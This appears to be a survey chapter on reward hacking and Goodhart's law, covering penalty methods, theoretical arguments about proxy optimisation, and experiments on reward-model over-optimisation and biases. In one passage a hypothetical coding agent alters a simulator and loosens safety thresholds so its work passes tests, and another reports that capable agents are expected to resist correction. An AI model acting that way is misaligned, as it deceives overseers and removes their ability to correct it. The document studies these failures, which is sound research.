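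To apply the idea, they train a separate network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's and use its output to estimate L. They tested this in the traffic and glucose simulators, a simulated pandemic, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. For the language model, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. These are the median true rewards over five runs:

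| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on decisions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking everywhere. Penalising occupancy helped most clearly in the glucose simulator, where the usual penalty achieved nothing. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. A KL penalty on occupancy did almost as well in the glucose simulator, at −48.9, and the advantage of χ² in the language model is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and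 a designer who can't observe true reward couldn't identify that strength.

### Training for the worst case

Liu and colleagues treat every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy as a candidate for the true one. Their *max-min* method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst candidate, which amounts to maximising the right side of their sharper bound. They compared it with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same five environments. The table gives results for four of them, on a scale where the reference policy scores zero:

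| Environment | True reward, Laidlaw and colleagues | True reward, max-min | Worst case, Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min makes the worst case much less bad but yields less true reward in the traffic and language model environments. The worst case is still below zero in every row, so the correlation didn't guarantee an improvement for either method. True reward still rose in seven of the eight cases. Those gains must depend on features of the environments that the correlation doesn't capture, such as errors less harmful than the worst ones it permits.

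Even these worst cases are optimistic, because they leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed, and the candidates can assign any reward to that behaviour. Part of the improvement comes from estimating L better. When Liu and colleagues trained the estimating network more thoroughly but kept the older objective, the worst case in traffic improved from −19,600 to −13,500. In the tomato world, the same change gave a worst case of −1.09, better than the −1.37 from max-min.

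The method needs a value for r, which nobody knows when true reward is hidden. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in the traffic environment to 0.9 in the glucose simulator. But choosing r this way doesn't change the actual correlation between the two rewards, so a worst case calculated at r = 0.9 is no guarantee if the actual correlation is 0.5.

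More knowledge of the true reward can make the guarantee positive. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights that can't be negative. The worst case is then +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic. These figures assume that the proxy and the true reward use the same features. But in traffic the true reward uses commuting time where the proxy uses speed, and in the pandemic it includes a political cost that the proxy omits. When the evaluation uses the right features, the worst cases are −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic.

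### Repairing the proxy

A designer can also collect new information about the error in the region that optimisation reaches. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction g and train a neural network to estimate g. Since V = U + g, g is the error with its sign reversed.

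Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Pair examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy.
3. Ask a person which example in each pair is better.
4. Update g to fit all the answers so far, and add it to the original proxy.

A random sample of 1,000 plans from the earlier pool contained about one manipulative plan. If the overseer compared ordinary plans with plans an optimiser had picked for ratings above 6, nearly every comparison would involve a manipulative plan.

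A wrongly ranked pair can be corrected either by raising the reward of the better example or by lowering that of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues penalise changes to the better example, so the network mostly learns to subtract reward from bad behaviour. They also penalise any correction where the original proxy already ranked the pair correctly. These penalties suit a proxy that is accurate for ordinary behaviour but overrates a few exploits. The method reduces both penalties over time, in case the proxy fails in some other way.

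The reference policy doesn't need to be good, since its behaviour only serves as a contrast. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, for a variant of the approach that explores more widely, the total reward lost during learning grows no faster than for an earlier method with a similar guarantee, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a finite set of situations and actions and a true reward that is linear in known features.

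In the reported experiments on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, repair matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn good policies. The preferences came from a program that favoured the example with the higher true reward more often when the difference was larger. If human raters were fooled by the same behaviour that the proxy wrongly rewards, they would give the wrong answer in exactly the comparisons needed to correct it, and the repaired proxy would still reward that behaviour.

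## The argument that optimising a proxy must end badly

Many people argue that optimising a proxy must end badly because every proxy is imperfect and capable systems optimise strongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a version of this argument as a common reason for concern about advanced AI.

These two premises aren't enough to prove the conclusion. Suppose an overseer never misjudges a plan by more than half a point. The plan she rates highest is at most one point worse than the best plan, however many plans she searches. This is because the best plan's rating is at most half a point below its true value, and the plan she chooses has a rating at least as high and a true value at most half a point below that rating. In general, if no error is larger than ε, the option with the highest U comes within 2ε of the highest possible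 V.

This bound helps only if it holds for every option the optimiser can reach, and checking ordinary plans can't establish that. Still, the bound shows that the argument needs a further premise about how large the errors get and which options have them.

### Three meanings of "badly"

An outcome can be bad in three ways, and each needs something different from the error:

| Conclusion | What it needs |
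|---|---|
| V falls short of what U promised | Uncalibrated ratings |
| V gains nothing | Proxy-only properties behind nearly all the extreme scores |
| V ends below its start | An error that depends on V |

A shortfall does no harm by itself, and imperfection alone doesn't guarantee one. Even very imprecise ratings avoid a shortfall on average if they are calibrated.

Optimising the proxy does not raise V if extreme scores come almost entirely from properties such as flattery, as they do when the error is independent of V and has a much heavier tail. Harmful properties could also cancel the gains from properties that raise both the score and V, but they would cancel them exactly only by coincidence.

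If the error is independent of V, selection can't push average V below its starting value. Even if the error depends on V, average V need not fall. For example, strict selection works well if the overseer makes her largest errors about good plans. The result depends on the error among the options the optimiser can reach, which may differ from the error in the pool the overseer checked.

### Omitted attributes and a limited budget

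*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives the worst of these outcomes from a model with no random error. In the model, an AI agent changes the state of the world, which consists of several attributes that people value. V rises with each attribute, but the proxy U includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses part of a limited budget, and each attribute has a minimum value.

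If the agent settles in a state that maximises U, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute without affecting U, then use the freed budget to increase an attribute that U includes, which would raise U further.

In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in U. They leave out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is harder still. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. It could then go through these stages:

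| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest V | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| V back at its starting level | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest U | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Achieving the last 1% of the proxy score lowers true value by almost two points, because by then even a tiny gain in revenue and engagement requires a large cut in the other two attributes.

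The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions for unlimited loss. Suppose that, ignoring the floors, the set of affordable states in which V is at least u is closed and bounded for every u. Then setting the floor on any omitted attribute low enough makes V end at or below any chosen level. For instance, let V = −e^(−a) − e^(−b), let the budget require a + b ≤ 0, and let U = a. With both attributes at zero, V is −2. Optimising U lowers V to −3.1 if the floor of b is −1, to −148 if it is −5, and to about −22,000 if it is −10.

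A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* summarised its theorem as the claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly "if there is an arbitrarily poor area of the space". That is roughly right, though the theorem also shows that optimising the proxy leads the agent there. The meta-review mentions a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

If U gives the correct value for the attributes it includes, the error X is minus the value of the omitted attributes. Each point of omitted value that the agent destroys therefore adds a point to X. Selection is harmful because the budget makes the attributes compete, as the teacher's ten hours did, and omission alone wouldn't make it harmful.

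This is also the model's weak point, because it rules out many mutual gains. Improving one attribute always uses up budget and never makes room for another. Suppose a platform cares only about revenue and well-being, starts with 6 of each, and has the same budget, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If it maximises revenue, well-being falls to zero and V falls from 12 to 10. But if unhappy users leave, so that revenue can't exceed twice well-being, maximising revenue requires keeping well-being at 4.5. Revenue then reaches 8.9 and V rises to 13.4.

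The theorems don't cover a proxy that includes every attribute but gives some too little weight. If the recommendation system's proxy gave diversity and well-being a third of the weight of the other two, optimising it would raise V from 16 to 17.9. The designers would need some measure of both attributes, but they could give them far too little weight and still raise V.

### Correlation under a fixed budget

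Competition for a budget may not show up in data about existing plans. Suppose authors work different numbers of hours but all split their time evenly between substance and persuasion. An hour of substance adds one point to both V and U, while an hour of persuasion adds two points to U and nothing to V.

| Author | Hours on substance | Hours on persuasion | V | X | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works 4 hours, splits them evenly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
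| Works 10 hours, splits them evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Works 10 hours, maximises the rating | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

V and X have a correlation of 1 among authors who split their time evenly, because those who work longer produce more of both. U and V are also perfectly correlated, so the overseer always picks the best plan. But an author who has ten hours and wants the highest rating spends none of them on substance. Across the different ways to spend ten hours, X = 2(10 − V), so V and X have a correlation of −1.

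If persuasion earned only half a point an hour, the correlation among existing authors would still be 1, but an author who maximised the rating would spend all ten hours on substance. The overseer therefore can't tell from the correlation which of the two cases she faces.

### Neth's balance conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

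The argument is too weak because harm also requires that the attributes the proxy omits can fall far enough to outweigh the gains in those it includes. In Neth's example, true value is V = x + y and the proxy is U = x. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising U leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so V ends at about 4.25. V therefore falls if both attributes start at 3 (V = 6) but rises if both start at 2 (V = 4).

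The condition is too strong because it excludes every V that has a lower limit. If an S-shaped function maps V into the range from 0 to 1, the ranking of states and the optimiser's path stay the same. The proxy therefore fails as before, even though the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest V, some omitted attribute is above its floor.
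- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, optimising U misses the best state. In the example, the highest possible V is 6.64, and optimising U ends 2.4 below it. Under Actual Balance, V ends lower than it started. Neth illustrates this with a department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers of slightly lower significance, but no number of papers would make up for the lowest possible significance.

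Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows that the optimiser reaches a state where the omitted attributes are at their floors, and Actual Balance is the condition that any such state is worse than the start. The condition may well hold for many real proxies, but someone has to check it for each one. In Neth's example, it holds when both attributes start at 3 and fails when they start at 2. Neth also points out that the results describe only the long run, so they don't show how soon V falls.

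As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the error consists of omitted value that competes with measured value, and the tail of the error's distribution does not matter.

### The argument from unknown tails

Tails are central to the argument of *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025). The paper starts from two premises. One is that training never fully satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation stops short of the best solution. The other is that no formal objective fully captures what developers want. The paper concludes that a gap between U and V is inevitable.

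Maier and colleagues draw on results from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi, which they take to suggest that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends mainly on whether the error or the true value has the heavier tail. They argue that in general-purpose AI the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so a thin-tailed error is unlikely and harmful over-optimisation is a "plausible default".

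The comparison of tails comes mostly from theorems that assume the error is independent of true value, V. Independent error can't push average V below its starting level, so a heavy tail in the error supports only the conclusion that optimising the proxy doesn't raise average V. Showing that average V falls requires a separate argument about how the error depends on V.

A large number of unconstrained dimensions does not imply a heavy tail either, because the sum of many small independent errors is approximately normal. A heavy tail requires at least one dimension along which extreme errors are fairly common, or a shared factor that makes many errors large at once.

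The tail also depends on the scale. Maier and colleagues suggest using e^(−loss) as the score of a trained model and note that any increasing transformation of the objective would work. Such a transformation preserves the ranking of models, but it can turn a heavy tail into a light one. If the loss is never negative, e^(−loss) lies between 0 and 1, so only a model with a very low V can have a very large positive error. The error then depends on V, which makes harm possible, but the theorems that compare the tails of independent quantities no longer apply.

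### Optimising a nearly random goal

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They compare two ways of acting without any information about what the designer wants. One is to follow a random policy. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. The other is to choose a random goal and pursue it with full knowledge of the world, which could change the world in ways nobody wants.

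A small example shows why optimising a random goal can be much worse than choosing a random policy. Suppose 900 of a robot's 1,000 policies make it fall over harmlessly, and the other 100 each lead to a different outcome, 99 of them terrible. A random policy leads to a terrible outcome 9.9% of the time. A random goal gives each of the 101 outcomes an equal chance of scoring highest, so an agent that optimises it reaches a terrible outcome 98% of the time. The 900 harmless policies all receive the same score, while the scores of the terrible ones vary widely, so this is another case in which the error has a larger spread among bad options.

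Marklund and colleagues then prove that the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information to keep expected V above a safety threshold. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, the first with a probability of heads equal to the threshold and the second with a probability slightly above the value of optimising a random goal. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. The minimum is then about 290 kilobytes if p is one in a million, and about 290 gigabytes if p is one in a trillion.

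Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D reflects the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, however long its full description is.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This rules out shared properties that would let a reward model generalise. If honesty usually improves outcomes, for example, a little information about honesty helps rank a huge number of them. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical values, but still rules out generalisation from one group to another. Marklund and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help much, because a whole group might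 be as hard to attain as a single outcome.

They also prove that, under a mild condition, optimising some proxy with very little information about V can beat the best random policy if a KL penalty keeps the optimisation weak enough. Their results therefore don't show that optimising a proxy must end badly.

### Correcting a proxy as it fails

The opposing argument is that the highest scores may come mainly from properties that raise both the proxy and true value, as they do if sound reasoning has a heavier tail than flattery. We can't tell which has the heavier tail just from knowing that the proxy is imperfect.

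Even if a proxy eventually fails, designers can replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the amount of V gained per unit of budget spent on it. In their recommendation example, sensitivity starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy made of revenue and engagement initially works well. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and V is at its maximum. If the designers let revenue and engagement climb to 7, the sensitivities of those two fall to 0.07 while the other two rise to 0.5, and the designers should switch to a proxy made of diversity and well-being.

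Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising the most sensitive attributes raises V near the current state, provided the agent doesn't waste resources. Without that condition, an agent might give up a huge amount of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the agent can also leave omitted attributes unchanged, a proxy that always consists of the most and least sensitive attributes leads to the best possible state.

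Neth objects that this requires designers to measure every attribute and its effect on V, when they use a proxy because they can't. A less demanding strategy is to optimise until V starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. Designers need to know only whether V is rising or falling. Neth notes that even this can be hard if the effects take time to appear or something else is changing V at the same time.

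### Locating the breaking point

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Nobody can write V down as a formula, so nobody can determine the tail of the error. Developers can't tell from the proxy score either. In the recommendation example, U rises at every stage, including those where V falls.

However, designers don't need to predict the decline to correct it, as long as they notice it in time to reverse it. Suppose that in the recommendation example U rises by one point a month and the designers learn about changes in V three months late. They stop optimising when U is about 13 and V is 18.6, which is still better than at the start. With a delay of five months, U reaches its maximum before they notice, and V is 14.1.

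Some damage is irreversible. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds for protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks if they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance, and a major blackout might be the first sign of these two.

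Maier and colleagues also expect highly capable agents to resist correction, because a system that keeps running and avoids changes to its goals can usually achieve a higher score. This adds an assumption about how agents behave that doesn't follow from Goodhart's law. If it is correct, the designers may no longer be able to replace the proxy when they discover the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method also requires the agent to let people change its proxy.

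Maier and colleagues therefore call for a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. But developers can't tell whether a particular limit is below the breaking point unless they know where that point is. In the recommendation example, giving up 1% of the highest possible proxy score keeps V at its starting level of 16. But in the example with substance and persuasion, an author who gives up 1% of the highest rating still spends only 12 minutes of the ten hours on substance.

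A quantilizer's cap avoids this difficulty because it limits expected damage wherever the breaking point is. That limit is reassuring only if the reference policy is safe enough.

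## Evidence from AI systems

Theory does not settle whether the errors in real proxies are independent of true value. Testing this requires a measure of true value, which usually nobody can observe. Experimenters therefore use a larger reward model in place of human judgement, or use questions with known answers.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose an experimenter optimises a proxy score U harder and harder and records the average true value V at each stage. The path of V can take three forms:

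| Path of average true value | If the error is independent of V | If the error depends on V |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Possible, with light-tailed error | Possible |
| Rises, then returns to its starting level | Possible, with heavy-tailed error | Possible |
| Falls below its starting level | Impossible | Possible |

If average true value falls below its starting level, the error is not independent of true value, because selection can't lower the average when the error is independent. However, no path of average true value confirms independence. A rise followed by a return to the starting level is consistent with independent heavy-tailed error, but the pool with one manipulative plan in a thousand followed the same path, and its errors depended on true value.

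A decline in true value that stops above the starting level rules out an independent normal error, under which a higher score always means a higher expected true value, but it doesn't rule out an independent heavy-tailed error.

Best-of-n sampling always favours higher scores, so the no-harm result applies to it exactly. Reinforcement learning can damage a language model in ways unrelated to how the reward model ranks answers. A fall in true value below its starting level would therefore be clearer evidence against independent error under best-of-n than under reinforcement learning.

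Best of n also compares answers to the same prompt. If the error were independent of true value among the answers to each prompt, the average true value of the selected answers could not fall for any prompt, or overall. An overall fall therefore shows that the error is not independent of true value for at least some prompts.

### A gold model in place of people

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the language model averaged zero before optimisation.

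The gold score rose and then declined. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for positive constants fitted separately to each curve. The fitted curves, and where they peak and return to zero, are:

| Method | Gold score | Peak | Return to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | d(a − bd) | d = a/(2b) | 4 times the KL divergence of the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b log d) | log d = a/b − 1 | 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak |

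Gao and colleagues describe the gold score rising and then declining, but they don't claim that it fell below its starting level. The formulas alone can't show whether it did, because the curves may return to zero only far beyond the data. The largest n they tested was 60,000, which is about 10 nats. A best-of-n curve crosses zero within that range only if it peaks by 2.5 nats, or an n of about 32.

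If both formulas held without limit, the gold score would eventually go to minus infinity, and the error could not be independent. The shape of the decline is a weaker hint that the error is not independent, because under independent heavy-tailed error the decline must eventually level off, whereas both fitted curves get steeper as d grows. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The decline therefore showed no clear sign of levelling off in that range, though it might do so at larger n.

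Since independent normal noise can't cause a decline, they expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause, and they give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep adding points for length in very long answers, where extra words no longer add true value.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they could withstand more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the value of a hardly changed with proxy size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

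One of the prompts behind the averages was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is also an imperfect proxy for a good answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. A fall in the gold score would show that a proxy's error depends on the gold score, which is not quite the same as depending on true value.

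In a post on the mathematics of best of n, OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. If the fitted curve for reinforcement learning applied there, the true objective would not fall back to its starting level until about 74 nats.

### Later experiments on over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Its stand-in for true value was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

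That study also tested a correction for length during training. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Excessive length was therefore not the only cause of the decline.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which appeared in September 2026, reports a much larger version of the 2022 experiment. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The evaluation used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, the researchers found the n with the highest average gold score and examined how that peak depended on M, the number of labelled pairs.

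The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit was clearly better with √(log M) than with log M only for the larger proxies. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by about 40%.

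The accompanying theory explains why the gain is limited without assuming that optimisation does any harm. It treats the gold scores of different answers as independent normal variables and proves that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving M arises because M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers.

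The proof shows that a proxy can come close to this limit by using one that equals the expected gold score given the comparisons, which makes it calibrated in the sense used earlier. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the expected gold score, so the gain levels off once the information in the comparisons runs out. If the gold score declines after a peak, the trained proxy was not calibrated among its highest-scoring answers.

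The gold scores were not exactly normal either. For four prompts chosen without regard to their scores, all the distributions had a longer tail on the low side, most strongly for a creative-writing prompt. Unusually bad answers were further from the average than unusually good ones, so if a proxy overrates some of the bad ones, more true value can be lost than gained.

### The tails of two reward models

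Kwa and colleagues instead measured the tail of the reward distribution, which requires no stand-in for true value. They tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The test texts were 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

They examined each distribution in several ways. A probability plot compares the sorted rewards with those expected from a normal or an exponential distribution, and the points form a straight line if the distribution fits. The Hill estimator uses the largest values to estimate how fast a power-law tail falls, and the estimate stabilizes if the tail is a power law.

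| Reward model | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Written by Llama | Approximately normal, with no stable Hill estimate |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Heavier than normal, otherwise ambiguous |

In the ambiguous case, the exponential plot had an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 for the largest values but fluctuated for lower ones. If 0.20 is the inverse of the power-law exponent, as is usual, the tail would fall as 1/x⁵. Kwa and colleagues think the estimate is also consistent with a light tail. They give more weight to the texts written by Llama, because no developer would start training from a model that produces random tokens.

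A sample of 16,000 texts would miss a reward model flaw that affects one text in 100,000 about 85% of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an automated search for token sequences with high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.24, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama.

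The paper gives the resulting gain in average reward as 0.02571, but the figures in its formula multiply to 0.019. The printed result would be correct if Llama's average reward were −0.3329 instead of +0.3329, so a minus sign may be missing. Either gain is tiny for 13.35 nats, which would be enough to keep only the best text in about 630,000. The search thus found no way to get an enormous reward with few nats, though it covered only a small part of the possible texts.

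### From the tail of the reward to the tail of the error

These measurements concern U, whereas the theorems about independent error need the tail of X. If X and V are independent, the step from one to the other is safe, because for any c,

$$P(U>t)\;\ge\;P(X>t+c)\,P(V\ge -c).$$

If c is chosen so that the last factor is at least one half, a heavy tail in X would also appear in U. A light-tailed reward therefore implies a light-tailed error.

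If the error is not independent of true value, a very large error can cancel against a very low true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't expect it in practice. However, it could arise from just a few answers that give dangerous advice but receive ordinary rewards. The error would then have a heavy tail that no plot of the rewards could reveal, as with ratings limited to a scale from 1 to 10.

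In that example, if the hidden danger is equally common at every level of reward, selecting for high rewards doesn't make dangerous advice more common. A light-tailed error can still do serious harm if its spread is larger among bad answers. The measurements are therefore better evidence about KL penalties than about harm. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues, under which the average reward can grow without limit at almost no KL divergence, requires a heavy tail in U itself, and neither reward model clearly had one.

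### Length, position and confidence

Studies of individual properties test independence more directly, because they show what kinds of answers receive undeserved points. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models at or near the top of a public ranking and an older one based on DeBERTa.

To isolate the effect of length, Fein and colleagues generated three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times as many words. A reward model unaffected by length should score both correct answers above the wrong one equally often. None of the five models tested did. The DeBERTa model favoured the padded answers, while several newer models penalised them, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.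 The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this correction went too far.

Padding doesn't change whether an answer is correct, so in this test length is a proxy-only property for the DeBERTa model, and brevity is one for the models that penalise length.

Length bias in a reward model may still do little damage. Fein and colleagues identified and removed a direction in each reward model's internal activations that distinguished long answers from short ones. When the reward models then picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Before the change, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question averaged 0.08 in absolute value. Across a mixed set of prompts, the same correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model,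 which shows how much a correlation can depend on the set of answers used to compute it.

An answer's position in a list is a clearer example of a property that can affect the proxy but not the true value, since moving the correct option from A to D can't improve it. All five reward models were biased toward some positions, with deviations of 2 to 28%.

Expressions of confidence affected the scores more strongly than length did in the best-of-64 test. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" and similar wording in front of some answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. A confident tone raises both the score and the answer's usefulness when the answer is right, but when the answer is wrong, it raises the score while misleading the reader.

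### Agreement with the user

To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which a reward model already scored the correct option highest. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the top-scoring option matched it. Ideally, the two would always match when the suggestion was correct and never match when it was incorrect.

| Reward model | Matches an incorrect suggestion | Matches a correct suggestion |
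|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Even correct suggestions made the DeBERTa model switch away from correct answers 40% of the time, so its problem may be general instability more than a preference for agreeing with the user. The AllenAI model shows that preference more clearly, since it almost always followed a correct suggestion and followed an incorrect one more than half the time. The test leaves out questions that the reward model couldn't answer, where a user's suggestion might be useful evidence.

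In the test with false beliefs described earlier, Shapira and colleagues found similar rates across several datasets and types of reward model. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement in the same way they had removed length, every reduction in harmful agreement also reduced helpful agreement or had some other drawback.

Giving answers points for agreeing with the user is good evidence that the error in a measure is not independent of true value, because the points go to wrong answers when the user is wrong and to correct answers when the user is right. The two effects could cancel across a mix of questions, but best of n chooses among answers to a single question, where the error favors correct answers if the user is right and wrong answers if the user is wrong.

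### Formatting and sorting the properties

There is less evidence on formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraphs as one of five stylistic biases and measures it by counting blank lines. This count shows how a reward model responds to formatting, but not whether the formatting helps readers. The best evidence on whether it helps is still Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that human judges mostly liked lists.

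Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. This measure's correlation with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They didn't control for answer quality, so a favoured style may sometimes be better.

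Sorted by their effects, the properties look like this:

| Property | Effect on true value | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a list | None | Proxy-only |
| Padding, or brevity in models that penalise length | Little or none if correctness is fixed | Mostly proxy-only |
| Lists and similar formatting | Positive in human judgements | Shared, on limited evidence |
| Confident tone | Positive if the answer is right, negative if wrong | Shared or harmful |
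| Agreement with the user | Positive if the user is right, negative if wrong | Shared or harmful |
| Style of a particular language model | Not separated from quality | Unclear |

Only the proxy-only properties fit the assumption of independent error, and then only if they are equally common in good and bad answers.

### When a correction lowers true value

Length can also carry information about quality, so a developer who penalises it may lose something useful. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against one of the Skywork reward models. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens of an answer. They repeated the training four times at each setting.

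Without the length penalty, training didn't change the model's factual accuracy or expressed confidence. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

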